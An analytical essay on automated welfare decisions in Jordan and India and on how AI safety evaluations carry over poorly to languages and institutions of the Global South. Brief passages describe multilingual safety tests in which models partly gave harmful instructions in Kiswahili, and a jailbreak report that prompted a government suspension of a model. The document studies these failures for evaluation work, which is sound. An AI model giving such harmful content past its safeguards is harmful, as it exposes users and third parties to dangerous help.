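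The most serious finding is that NAF undercounts the households of Jordanian women married to foreigners. It counts only Jordanian members, and these women generally cannot pass on their citizenship. A woman whom the researchers call Fatima had an Egyptian husband, four children and a family income of 300 dinars a month. That is 50 dinars for each of the six family members, but NAF treated her as a household of one, which puts her income per person at 300 dinars or more. Better statistics would not correct this, because officials intended the calculation to work this way.

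Human Rights Watch did not draw a representative sample, so its interviews show how the ranking can go wrong but not how often. Many interviewees were guessing why they had been rejected, because NAF told them only that they were "not among the poorest". The agency received about 100,000 appeals in the first nine months or so of 2022 and had 107 employees working on the whole programme. In a 2020 survey of applicants for NAF and UNICEF, 67 percent did not know that the helpline existed.

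### What Jordan has changed since

The World Bank defended the programme as among the "most redistributive and cost-effective" in Jordan. NAF pointed out that owning an old car never excludes anyone by itself and that about a quarter of beneficiaries own one. In the sample Janz and Nimeh used, 18 percent of beneficiary families had a car at the start, compared with 35 percent of other families. Both figures support NAF's claim about exclusion, but neither shows that NAF gives car ownership the right weight.

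Janz and Nimeh also compared families just below the cut-off with families just above it. Two years later, those receiving cash were nearly eight percentage points less likely to own a car. They may have avoided buying one to stay eligible, as the registrations in Burbaita would suggest, or the payments may have been too small to save from. The comparison is weaker because the researchers had to drop many families close to the cut-off, and because officials had checked the records of rejected families less carefully.

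Janz and Nimeh published the full model in an appendix, so the test is less secret than it was. They also recommended that NAF stop using the higher of two incomes and simplify the additional rules. In summer 2024, when Janz and Nimeh were writing, officials were revising the test with newer data.

The programme has also grown. In September 2026, NAF's director, Khitam Al Shinikat, said in Saraya News' *من 40 إلى 136 دينارا .. المعونة الوطنية توضح قيمة الدعم النقدي للأسر* that all of NAF's monthly programmes together reached 248,282 families, after the government added 15,000 in 2024 and another 15,000 in 2025. She also confirmed that NAF still ranks families with 57 indicators, a method that Human Rights Watch wanted Jordan to abandon.

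### One name, two men

Telangana's Samagra Vedika can make a different kind of error by attributing a true fact about one person to another, as when it misidentified Bismillah Bee's husband as a car owner. The Pulitzer Center reporters found that the state police first used the software to identify criminals.

A simplified matching rule shows the difficulty. Suppose the software scores two names by the share of their distinct words that appear in both. "Syed Ali" and "Syed Hyder Ali" share two of three distinct words, a score of 67 percent. If the threshold for a match is 60 percent, the software wrongly identifies the rickshaw puller as a car owner. A threshold of 70 percent would avoid this mistake, but it would also fail to match two records of the same man if one clerk entered him as Syed Ali and another as Syed Mohammed Ali. Comparing addresses or dates of birth as well helps if both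 databases record them correctly.

Telangana cancelled about 1.9 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019. It also rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. Some families learned of a cancellation only at the ration shop. One family said the machine there had recognised none of their fingerprints, according to The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana's poor of food rations amid lockdown* (2020). The Supreme Court took up the cancellations on 27 April 2022. The judges noted that the state had used 17 parameters, and they asked its chief secretary for an explanation, according to The News Minute's *Should be cautious, SC pulls Telangana over 19 lakh cancelled ration cards*. A state can also cancel a card after a death, a move or a real rise in income, so the number of cancelled cards does not show how many false matches there were.

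Bee and at least four other women took their own cases to the state's High Court. According to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*, the court found two of the petitioners eligible in November 2023, but they then had to wait for the state to issue new cards. Two months after the ruling, Telangana was using the same system to assess new applications, South First reported.

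In 2025, The Reporters' Collective's *ECI gave access to voter data to state govt, pvt companies* revealed that India's Election Commission had shared voters' details and photographs with Telangana, which hired private firms to work with the data. The state's chief electoral officer confirmed in a letter of 23 September 2025 that the data had been used beyond its original purpose, according to The Reporters' Collective's *Top ECI official confirm voter data leak* (2025). These reports do not concern ration cards, but they show how information people gave for one purpose can be used for another.

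Across India, states and territories have deleted 24.9 million ration cards since 2020, for various reasons, according to central government figures in Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years*. Somebody would have to visit a sample of the affected families to learn how many were eligible.

### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

Researchers did make such visits in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. The government there wanted to stop shopkeepers from selling subsidised grain on the open market, so from August 2016 it gave ration shops machines that checked each customer's fingerprint against the Aadhaar identity database. A family could use the machine only if it had linked at least one member's Aadhaar number to its ration card.

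Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar persuaded the state to introduce the machines in random order for their study, *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020). Of 132 sub-districts, 87 got the machines early and 45 got them later. They followed a panel of 3,840 households, chosen to represent 15.1 million beneficiaries, and compared what the households received with what the state sent to the shops. The difference is leakage, food that the state pays for but beneficiaries never get.

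In the areas still waiting for machines, leakage was 20 percent of the value sent, and the fingerprint checks did not reduce it. The average household received about as much food as before, but its cost of collecting the food rose by 17 percent, partly because wasted trips doubled. The 23 percent of households with no linked number when the study began were poorer and less educated than the rest, and they fared much worse. They lost an average of 49 rupees' worth of food a month, more than a tenth of what they would otherwise have received, and their chance of getting nothing rose by ten percentage points.

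The checks saved nothing because they addressed a minor form of fraud. At most three percent of cards belonged to "ghosts", people who did not exist. Most of the missing food had been meant for real families, and a fingerprint check does not stop a shopkeeper from handing over less than the machine records. Households in the survey regularly reported receiving less than they had signed for.

In July 2017 the state added a second step, called reconciliation. It used the machines' records to work out how much grain each shop should still have, and reduced the next delivery by that amount. In the first month, the value of deliveries to areas that got the machines early fell by 37 percent. About two-thirds of that drop came from reduced leakage, and the other third was food that beneficiaries no longer got. Many shopkeepers had apparently already sold the grain that the state expected them to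 have, and passed part of the shortage on to their customers. Shopkeepers and customers both disliked the policy, and the state suspended it after four months.

Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million people lost their rations at some point during the two reforms, most of them during reconciliation. The journal version, *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2025), keeps this estimate. The estimate for the fingerprint checks alone, about 300,000 people, comes from the randomised comparison and is only marginally significant. The estimate for reconciliation is less certain because the state introduced reconciliation everywhere at once, so the researchers had to compare the results with earlier trends.

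The researchers blame most of the harm on haste. They calculate that the state could have cut leakage by about three-quarters without taking food from anyone if it had written off the grain already missing. They had earlier studied biometric payments in Andhra Pradesh, where the government introduced cards over several years and let officials pay people by hand when the technology failed. Leakage fell there, and beneficiaries did not lose out. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors called the researchers' summary of their findings misleading and held that a short episode of reconciliation did not change the diagnosis of "pain without gain". That diagnosis is right for the fingerprint checks, but reconciliation did bring a gain, which went to the treasury.

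### Counting both kinds of error

Welfare systems can make errors of exclusion, which deny benefits to people entitled to them, and errors of inclusion, which pay people who are not entitled or do not exist. Governments usually measure errors of inclusion more carefully because these payments appear in their accounts.

Between October 2016 and May 2018, Jharkhand also deleted 144,161 ration cards, six percent of the total. Muralidharan and colleagues found that 88 percent of the deleted cards belonged to real households. Through their survey, they confirmed that about 1.5 percent of all cards were ghosts.

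| Per 1,000 ration cards | If the state had deleted none | After the deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Real households that lost their card (exclusion) | 0 | 53 |
| Ghost cards still in use (inclusion) | 15 | 8 |
| Ghost cards removed | 0 | 7 |
| Real households that kept their card | 985 | 932 |
| **Total errors** | **15** | **61** |

The state removed seven ghosts and cut off 53 real households. A minister who prefers this result must think that leaving one ghost on the rolls is more than seven times as bad as cutting off one real household. Anyone who gives extra weight to losses among the worse off would reject it. In the accounts, however, all 60 deletions look like savings. Officials in Jharkhand often pointed to lower grain deliveries as proof that corruption had fallen.

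The table probably overstates exclusion errors, since some of the real households may have moved away or become ineligible for another reason. It may also understate the number of ghost cards. If three percent of cards were ghosts, which is the survey's highest estimate, 23 ghosts would remain after the deletions instead of eight.

Moving a threshold usually reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, but a government can reduce both by gathering more information, for example by sending someone to the house before deleting a card. Visits cost money, and in Jordan they caused new problems. One couple said a NAF interviewer on a video call asked them to point the camera at "something messy" to prove they were in need.

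### Which of these systems are AI?

Jordan uses a fixed formula. Human Rights Watch could not establish this in 2023, and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, whom it consulted, thought one official description sounded like a bizarre account of a neural network. Janz and Nimeh's account shows that the current formula does not learn from new cases. Statisticians estimated the weights once, from a survey, and NAF applies them to everyone.

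The Jharkhand system was mostly record-keeping. Its scanners recognised patterns in fingerprints, but the losses from the checks were concentrated among families with a missing entry in a database. The reconciliation step involved only subtraction.

Samagra Vedika is harder to classify. Its record matching could use hand-written rules or a trained model, and outsiders cannot tell which because Posidex, the company that supplied the technology, did not answer The Reporters' Collective's questions. In Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024), David Nolan describes the system as opaque and as using AI and algorithms.

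None of the three systems clearly depends on machine learning. Sceptics can fairly object when advocates list them as examples of "AI risk", because they provide no evidence about what advanced models can do and contain no frontier model for an AI safety institute to test. "Automated decisions" would be a more accurate name. They are still good evidence of deployment risk, because each harm depended on whether an institution gave notice, sent a visitor or allowed an exception when it acted on a result.

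Machine learning could make some of these problems worse. Jordan's formula fits in an appendix, where anyone can see how much owning a car counts against a family, but an applicant could learn almost nothing from the weights of a large neural network. The World Bank is already financing a social registry in Tunisia that uses machine learning to detect fraud.

### The case for targeting

The best defence of these systems is that poor countries cannot pay everybody. NAF spends about 21 million dinars a month on 1.15 million people, or roughly 18 dinars each. If it divided the same money among Jordan's more than 11 million residents, each would get less than two dinars. Targeted cash also replaced benefits that went to rich and poor alike. *Unified Cash Transfer Program* (Hickey and Steyn, 2024) describes it as part of a move away from universal subsidies for bread and energy.

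Some evidence suggests that the ranking directs aid to poorer families on average. In Janz and Nimeh's data, beneficiary families reported an income of 53 dinars per person when they applied, compared with 116 for those who received nothing. The registry also let NAF send cash to 237,000 households early in the pandemic. In *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024), the World Bank credits digital payments with reducing errors and improving access, although applicants in remote villages told Human Rights Watch that they spent several dinars on buses and fees to collect the money.

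Much of the exclusion in Jordan comes from the budget. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, so even a perfect formula would have turned away about 280,000 of them. The International Labour Organization found that Jordan's social assistance reached less than a third of people who were officially poor.

Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to move to benefits for whole categories of people, such as children, older people and people with disabilities. Applicants would prove eligibility with a birth certificate or a medical record, so nobody would have to estimate their income. The consultancy Development Pathways estimates that a modest package would cost 280 million dinars in the first year, close to NAF's entire 2026 budget of 285 million, rising to slightly above two percent of GDP by 2035. The change would end most errors of the kind that hurt Mariam's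 family. But some of the money would go to comfortable families, so unless the budget grew, many poor families who now receive 100 dinars would get less. Whether to accept that is a political choice, with respectable reasons on both sides.

### What the right to social security requires

Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, warned of a "digital welfare dystopia" in a 2019 report to the General Assembly on the "digital welfare state". He argued that governments present automation as neutral and scientific when it often comes with smaller budgets, fewer beneficiaries and closer surveillance of the poor. The warning fits Jharkhand fairly well, since saving money was one of the aims there. It fits Jordan less well, because NAF's budget rose from 100 million dinars in 2019 to 285 million in 2026 and the programme now reaches people the old one did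 not cover.

The right to social security does not forbid states from ranking applicants. Since the covenant lets states build up welfare gradually, a family that receives no benefits because the money has run out has not necessarily suffered a violation. Human Rights Watch's demand that Jordan give up poverty targeting goes further than the covenant clearly requires.

The duty not to discriminate, however, applies immediately, whatever the state's budget. Leaving Fatima's children out of the household count is therefore the clearest violation in the Jordanian case, and it would still be one if a clerk had done the calculation by hand. The right also requires a procedure through which people can learn why they were refused and challenge the decision. Fatima appealed online, and NAF upheld its decision without giving a reason. If its reply had included a line stating the household size it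 used, she would have known what to contest.

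## AI models tested for one setting and used in another

Jordan and Telangana at least built their systems for the people they would affect. Large language models, the software behind chatbots, are usually built and tested elsewhere before they reach a poorer country. Orembo claims that such a model can pass every frontier evaluation and still do harm abroad, because safety frameworks are written as if every country had working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity and internet, jobs that leave records, and journalists and civic groups able to expose failures. A company's transparency report can lead to a lawsuit or an inquiry in a country with all of these, but it may lead to nothing elsewhere. *Contextualising AI governance frameworks for the Global Majority* (Subramanian, Dash and Yadav, 2026) reports that speakers at a meeting before India's 2026 AI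 summit made the same complaint.

The more important reading of Orembo's claim is that a model can pass a test of the very thing it will do, such as answering health questions, and then fail at it in another country. Another reading is that a model can pass frontier evaluations and still translate badly. This is true but not very interesting, because those evaluations test for things such as help with weapons, not translation quality.

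### What a pass means

To test a safeguard, evaluators collect prompts, run the model on them, and have a person or another model judge each answer. The model passes if the share of bad answers stays below a limit. The result describes only that model's answers to those prompts, in the languages tested, according to that judge. Anyone who relies on it in another setting assumes that the differences between the settings don't affect the result.

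Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model gives harmful answers to 1 percent of health questions in English and 11 percent in Swahili. Its developer tests it on 1,000 questions, mostly in English. A clinic where most patients speak Swahili then asks it another 1,000.

| | English questions | Swahili questions | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test | 900 (9 harmful) | 100 (11 harmful) | 20 |
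| Use in the clinic | 200 (2 harmful) | 800 (88 harmful) | 90 |

The developer sees a failure rate of 2 percent and the clinic gets 9 percent, although nobody has changed the model.

A harmful answer hurts someone only if nobody catches it. Suppose doctors and pharmacists in the developer's country would catch 90 percent of such answers, while one overworked nurse in the clinic catches 30 percent. Then 2 harmful answers per 1,000 questions go uncaught in the developer's country and 63 in the clinic. The language mix multiplies the harm by 4.5 and the weaker checks multiply it by 7. A developer could find the language problem by testing in Swahili, but could not learn how many nurses the clinic has by testing the model alone.

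The content of a test can also fit one place better than another. A fraud safeguard that works on emails about bank accounts may miss a scam involving mobile money, which many people in East Africa use to pay for things. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) points out that users in the Global South often mix languages such as Hindi and English when they write, while developers design many safety filters in English and check them on standard text in widely used languages.

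### What the UN's scientific panel found

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to assess the evidence on AI for governments. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel first met in March 2026 and took about three months to write the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which came out on 1 July. The panel plans a comprehensive report for 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026). The preliminary findings do not represent the UN's official views, and members agreed on them broadly but not on every point. The panel's mandate excludes policy prescriptions and military AI.

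The panel found that developers train and optimise models for only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. It cites an estimate that over 1,000 languages already have enough speakers, data and digital infrastructure for AI to serve them properly. The panel also found that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little machine-readable text, and that most evidence about AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking places.

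Some of the panel's claims are better supported than others. The panel states that gaps between dominant and neglected languages are not narrowing, but it cites only two surveys of research on bias and a list of research questions for the Global South, which is thin support for a claim about a trend. To show that institutions change AI's effects, the panel compares the United States with Denmark. In the United States, employment fell by roughly 15 percent in relative terms among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, while researchers in Denmark found almost no effect on jobs or wages. Institutions may well explain part of the difference, but the American figure covers only young workers in exposed jobs.

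On human rights, the panel says that biased systems can discriminate unlawfully and that opaque ones make it harder for people to get a remedy. It recommends human rights due diligence throughout a system's life. Some of its evidence here comes from countries that it considers overrepresented: at least 14 wrongful arrests in the United States after police used facial recognition, and more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities. But one finding comes from a study of 37 countries, in which language models rated countries with tighter control of the media more favourably, possibly because the models had learned from text that those states shaped. A test that asked the same questions only about a country with a free press would not reveal this pattern.

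The health research fits Orembo's account well. In India, software has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, and the panel attributes the benefit partly to an existing care network that made sure patients got follow-up treatment. Similar software had performed very well in the laboratory but ran into problems in Thailand, where Emma Beede and colleagues at Google watched nurses use it in 11 clinics. They reported in 2020 that it had rejected 21 percent of about 1,800 eye photographs as too poor to assess. Many clinics had no room dark enough for good pictures, and slow internet connections delayed the results.

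### Antibiotics and insecticides

The panel cites errors in Tigrinya machine translation, which turned smallpox into syphilis, gonorrhoea into diabetes, and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides.

These examples come from *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025), which used a publicly available system to translate sentences from existing medical datasets into Amharic and Tigrinya, then classified the errors. Mistakes were most common where the original sentence contained medical terms, descriptions of procedures, synonyms or figurative language, or where the word order differed. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* reports another mistranslation of figurative language. At the February 2026 launch of the network, which tests AI in local conditions,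 a speaker described a model that had turned "waters have broken", a sign that labour is starting, into "thrown away water".

Nigatu and colleagues also tried rephrasing the English sentence before translating it, and translating it through a related language first. Neither of these simple fixes reduced the clinical risk where the underlying translation model was poor. A hospital therefore cannot easily fix the problem with careful wording, and somebody has to build a better model.

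That takes data, and little exists for Tigrinya. Most studies of Tigrinya translation use fewer than 20,000 pairs of matching sentences, according to *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025). The language has over 10 million speakers according to *Low-Resource English-Tigrinya MT* (2025), or 7 to 9 million according to the panel. Companies have little commercial reason to collect more Tigrinya text.

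Orembo took the insecticide example from the panel, and it also appears in Chandran's article *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere* (2026). Orembo told Chandran that the heart of the issue was "who gets to define what counts as a safety problem", in a passage that *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes* (2026) quotes. These accounts all describe the same study, which tested a translation tool on sentences from datasets. The study is good evidence that machine translation can fail dangerously in neglected languages, but it does not show that a patient came to harm. It is much weaker evidence about models that passed a safety test first, because nobody had declared this tool safe for medical use.

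### How much weaker are the safeguards?

Safeguards have generally been weaker in languages with little training data than in English. Two measurements from 2026 suggest that the difference is real but smaller than some rhetoric implies.

The larger one, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), was a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and other government bodies, including Kenya's. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two open-weight models that anyone can download, in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set contained 699 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get around safeguards. Another model judged the answers, and human annotators who knew the language checked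 the verdicts.

Results in every language stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of the English ones. Annotators found more than 80 percent of one model's answers acceptable and more than 60 percent of the other's, so the choice of model may have mattered as much as the language. Results in Japanese and Mandarin were also worse than in English, so the gap was not confined to the languages of poor countries. But made-up or meaningless answers were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. In Kiswahili and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

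*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a smaller test of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. The researchers gave it the same 75 harmful requests in six languages and used an automatic classifier to label the answers. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, 5 in Tagalog, 8 each in Swahili and Bengali, and 14 in Hindi and Yoruba together. The rate across the five languages other than English was 9.3 percent (35 of 375). With only 75 requests per language, a score of zero is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4 percent, so the model is probably safer in English, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The researchers regard this gap as what remains after two more years of multilingual safety training since similar tests of GPT-4 in late 2023. If they are right, the safety gap between languages has been narrowing, whatever has happened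 to the gap in accuracy.

Both tests relied on translated prompts, and Vij and colleagues found that literal translation isn't good enough. English names left in prompts mixed the languages, and some prompts referred to Japanese media figures whom few people elsewhere would recognise. A model can also seem safe because it works poorly in a language. If it answers a dangerous question in Telugu with nonsense, it hasn't helped a criminal, but it won't help a patient either. All three models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026.

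These tests partly answer Orembo's complaint that evaluators seldom include the relevant languages. But Kenya's part in them was limited. Singapore's institute ran the models in all ten languages, and the Kenyan team annotated answers. In a later exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers also wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record that they ran a model themselves, though that doesn't prove they couldn't have. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed a test without controlling the computing power, funding and model access behind it were at most partly independent.

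Prices also differ by language, so people with less money can end up paying more for worse answers. This is a problem of fair distribution more than of safety. Using AI in a language with little training data can cost up to five times as much as equivalent use in English, according to UNDP's *Building Safer AI for All Languages*. One reason is that developers charge by the token, a fragment of text, and models usually break words in these languages into more tokens.

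### Why many people want these tools anyway

In *Building LLMs?*, Popken and Raman (2026) interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about language models in law, journalism and education. Practitioners in the Global South tended to use the models for more ambitious work. People in South America, Africa, Asia and the Middle East generally described good effects on their communities, while those in Europe, North America and Oceania were more often cautious. These accounts suggest that exported models do not only do harm.

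People seem to use these tools mainly because they fill gaps. In Singapore's small claims tribunals, where people appear without lawyers, a chatbot gives them free legal information. An AI tutor in the United Arab Emirates translates lessons between English and Arabic for thousands of students. South African journalists let software write up routine sports results and use the time saved for longer stories. In Mexico, a teacher had students ask ChatGPT maths and physics questions and then check its answers. But some Mexican schools have only one computer, and some teachers said nobody had told them how to use the tools.

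The study is useful but limited. Its 56 interviews covered 24 countries, just over two per country, and people with no access to a language model could not describe using one at work. Several examples come from Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are richer than most of Europe, so we can infer little from them about a clinic in rural Ethiopia. Favourable opinions from interviewees are also weaker evidence than measured results.

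The panel reports that health workers in Rwanda responded well to an AI support tool that translated to and from Kinyarwanda, and that later studies in Kenya found better health outcomes when clinicians had similar support in English. It also cites a health assistant in one country's national app that was right in 93 percent of first assessments, compared with 85 percent for a similar foreign product. Local adaptation seems to have helped, but the foreign product may still have been better than having no assistant.

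In the invented clinic, 63 errors per 1,000 questions got past the nurse. Suppose that before the model arrived, the nurse had nobody to ask and made 100 serious mistakes in the same number of cases. The patients are then better off with the model, and a ban would hurt them. They are also much worse protected than patients in the developer's country, where 2 errors got through. A nurse deciding whether to use the model should compare the 63 errors with the 100 mistakes made without it, while someone asking whether the developer and the health ministry have treated these patients fairly should compare them with the 2 errors in the developer's country.

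Popken and Raman themselves warn that ambitious uses make harm more likely and more severe. When a model replaces a lawyer instead of assisting one, nobody is left to notice a wrong answer. A government that can point to a free chatbot may also feel less pressure to pay for legal aid, even though it still has a duty to provide access to justice.

### Better tests, or something more?

A defender of the technical safety framing can accept nearly all of this evidence and conclude that developers need better tests, which could mean writing prompts in each language instead of translating them, hiring local judges, and following what happens after release. The panel comes close to this view when it says that evaluators should assess the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, and not just the model. Better tests would help a lot. If the developer in the invented example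 brought the Swahili failure rate down to 1 percent, 7 errors would get past the nurse instead of 63.

Because the clinic has only one nurse, that is still seven times the figure in the developer's country, where only one error would now get through. A good evaluation of the whole system could measure how often the nurse catches a mistake, but the health ministry would have to hire a second nurse. Testing also cannot give an injured patient a court to go to. The export problem therefore invalidates the inference from "this model passed" to "this model is safe here", but not the technical framing itself. A busy procurement office could easily make that inference, though careful safety researchers would not.

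The results of dangerous-capability tests carry over to other countries better than those of most tests, because a model's ability to help someone make a weapon doesn't depend on local institutions, such as the courts in Nairobi. The damage might still be worse in a country with fewer means of responding.

Someone also has to decide that a test in Tigrinya is worth paying for. Popken and Raman found that no company they spoke to had evaluated harms in numerous countries at once, and that companies that assessed human rights risks mostly did so only after a model was already part of a product. The rights framing helps here because, under the Guiding Principles, a company should repeat its due diligence when it enters a new market, whether or not the market is profitable enough to justify the cost.

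Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, show how the two framings can work together. In their method, an evaluator picks a task that could threaten a particular right, measures how serious, widespread and likely the failures are, and interprets the results in terms of that right. They tried it on political news reporting. Measuring likelihood as well as severity is a useful idea borrowed from risk assessment.

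*The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that more data and more published scores don't address the cause of the gap, which is decades of underinvestment in digital infrastructure for languages such as Hausa and Oromo. That is probably right about the cause, but a government that did invest would need the scores to find out whether the investment had worked.

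Not every country can write its own tests. Orembo proposes pooling the work in a regional African institute, and the speakers Subramanian and colleagues heard wanted shared safety thresholds and cross-border incident reports as well as local standards. Developers could start more cheaply by publishing which languages and uses they had tested. A hospital in Tigray could then see that nobody had checked the model in Tigrinya, but would still have to decide whether to use it.

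## The African safety agenda and the 2026 UN talks

The regional institute that Orembo proposes would need computing power to test frontier models, and Africa has very little. Several proposals from African researchers, Southern governments and civil society groups in 2025 and 2026 start from this shortage. They illustrate what supporters of the rights framing want governments and companies to do. They also show that Southern governments, speaking as a bloc, ask for a fairer share of AI much more readily than for human rights.

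### Who has the computers

The United Nations panel cites an estimate that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent, which leaves 10 percent for all other countries. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people and the other countries have about 79 percent, so the United States has roughly 140 times as much of this computing power per person as they do. The ratio is rough because the estimate leaves out smaller machines, and owners don't always disclose what they have.

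According to Segun and colleagues, Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but hosts less than 1 percent of its supercomputers and 2 percent of its data centres. These figures are counts of machines and buildings, so a small data centre in Accra is counted the same as a huge one in Texas, and Africa's share of AI computing power could well be lower.

Hosting a data centre is also different from controlling it. Huawei plans to invest 430 million dollars in African data centres, and Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a billion-dollar programme for Kenya in 2024. A data centre in Nairobi might therefore count as African even though an American company owns it.

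A country can rent computing power abroad, but that does not ensure it can inspect the AI systems it uses. The UN panel concludes that most states depend on AI systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt, and that even many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Segun and colleagues add that African groups struggle to run complex automated evaluations because these need so much computing power. This gives even people who care only about model risk a reason to want computing power shared more widely.

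### The suspension of Fable 5

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how quickly people can lose access to a system that another country controls. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 had been open to the public for three days, while Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, had been available only to a few cybersecurity partners. Domino and Weedon criticise the suspension for its lack of clear process.

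Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

The suspension is weak evidence of harm. Yasmine Abdillahi, who analysed it for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, accepts that few institutions had come to depend on such new models. It is much better evidence of dependence on one government, which could end access within hours. Users in Lagos or Jakarta got no warning and could not appeal. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan,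 2026).

A state may sometimes have to act without warning. If the jailbreak had created serious new ways to attack computer systems, a notice period would have helped the attackers. Anthropic's own tests suggested it had not, because every model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the one working exploit in the report that alarmed officials. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying this, but a human rights lawyer would have asked for much the same process.

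Abdillahi considers four ways for African governments to reduce their exposure:

- They could require AI companies to run their models on local servers. This would give limited protection, because US export controls follow the company and the technology wherever the server is.
- They could buy Chinese systems, and so depend on China as well.
- They could build African computing centres and models, which might take five to ten years.
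- They could bargain as a bloc, which is Abdillahi's preference because it could begin soonest.

Abdillahi cites the 1990s dispute over encryption as a precedent for bargaining as a bloc. The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon, and American firms sold weakened versions abroad. The European Union won looser rules for its members first, and African states benefited later from a change they had not shaped. But the European Union was a large market, and American companies may be able to do without African markets more easily.

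Abdillahi also does not distinguish Chinese models with open weights from those without. Chinese developers release many models with open weights, which a ministry can download and run on its own machines. Nobody in Beijing or Washington can switch off that copy, so the ministry would not have lost its system on a Friday evening. It would still depend on foreign developers for new versions and on foreign manufacturers for chips, and it would have to check the model for political bias and security flaws.

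### What African researchers want

The fullest African proposal is the white paper by Segun and colleagues, published in August 2025. Its 25 authors include people who work on catastrophic risk, among them Cecil Abungu, who argues that Southern countries should pay attention to highly capable AI. The paper takes its categories of malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk from the first *International AI Safety Report*. Under these headings it discusses very different dangers, such as voice-cloning fraud against mobile-money users, the loss of call-centre jobs, terrorist propaganda and electronic waste.

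One of their headings mentions "loss of control", but the text beneath it is about autonomous drones, mercenaries and militants who might capture military technology. It doesn't discuss a model escaping its operators' control, so the paper does less to connect the two agendas than its list of authors might suggest.

Their most quoted finding is that only 11 of the 41 African countries in the Global Index on Responsible AI (26.8 percent) showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Several of the researchers work at the organisation that produces the index. They looked for government frameworks, government actions and initiatives by non-state actors, and counted a country if it had any one of these. Only Kenya had evidence of all three, and its framework was a passage in a digital plan calling for a future AI strategy.

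The number is also out of date, because data collection ended in November 2023, before the African Union adopted its continental AI strategy and South Africa published a draft policy. The sample also left out thirteen African countries, so the true share for the whole continent at the time could have been anywhere from 20 to 44 percent, depending on what those countries were doing.

Segun and colleagues make five proposals:

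1. Governments should base AI safety policy on human rights, with strong laws and a say for the communities affected.
2. Africa should have its own AI safety institute, which would test local models and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier ones.
3. Schools, universities and civil society groups should teach people about AI and its risks.
4. An early warning system should detect deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages.
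5. The African Union should hold a yearly forum on AI safety and security, which would also negotiate with technology companies on behalf of its members.

The human rights proposal comes first, but it is the least specific. Segun and colleagues call for legal safeguards and accountability but do not name a regulator, a complaints procedure or a form of compensation. The institute and the forum are much closer to something a government could budget for.

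The early warning system may also conflict with the human rights proposal. It would monitor social media, messaging and radio in real time and alert the authorities, among others. Suppose it scans a million posts, of which 1,000 incite violence. If it catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others, it will flag 900 dangerous posts and 19,980 harmless ones, so more than 95 percent of the flagged posts will be harmless. A careful newsroom could check the posts before acting, but police who wanted to arrest critics might not.

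Segun and colleagues know about this danger. They report that Ugandan police credited facial recognition with helping to catch more than 836 suspects, while activists feared it would be used against dissent. They also report that Nigeria's government asked Twitter for a way to delete posts it considered inappropriate. It would make sense to limit the system to public posts, send its alerts to independent monitors and let people challenge being flagged.

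### The first Global Dialogue

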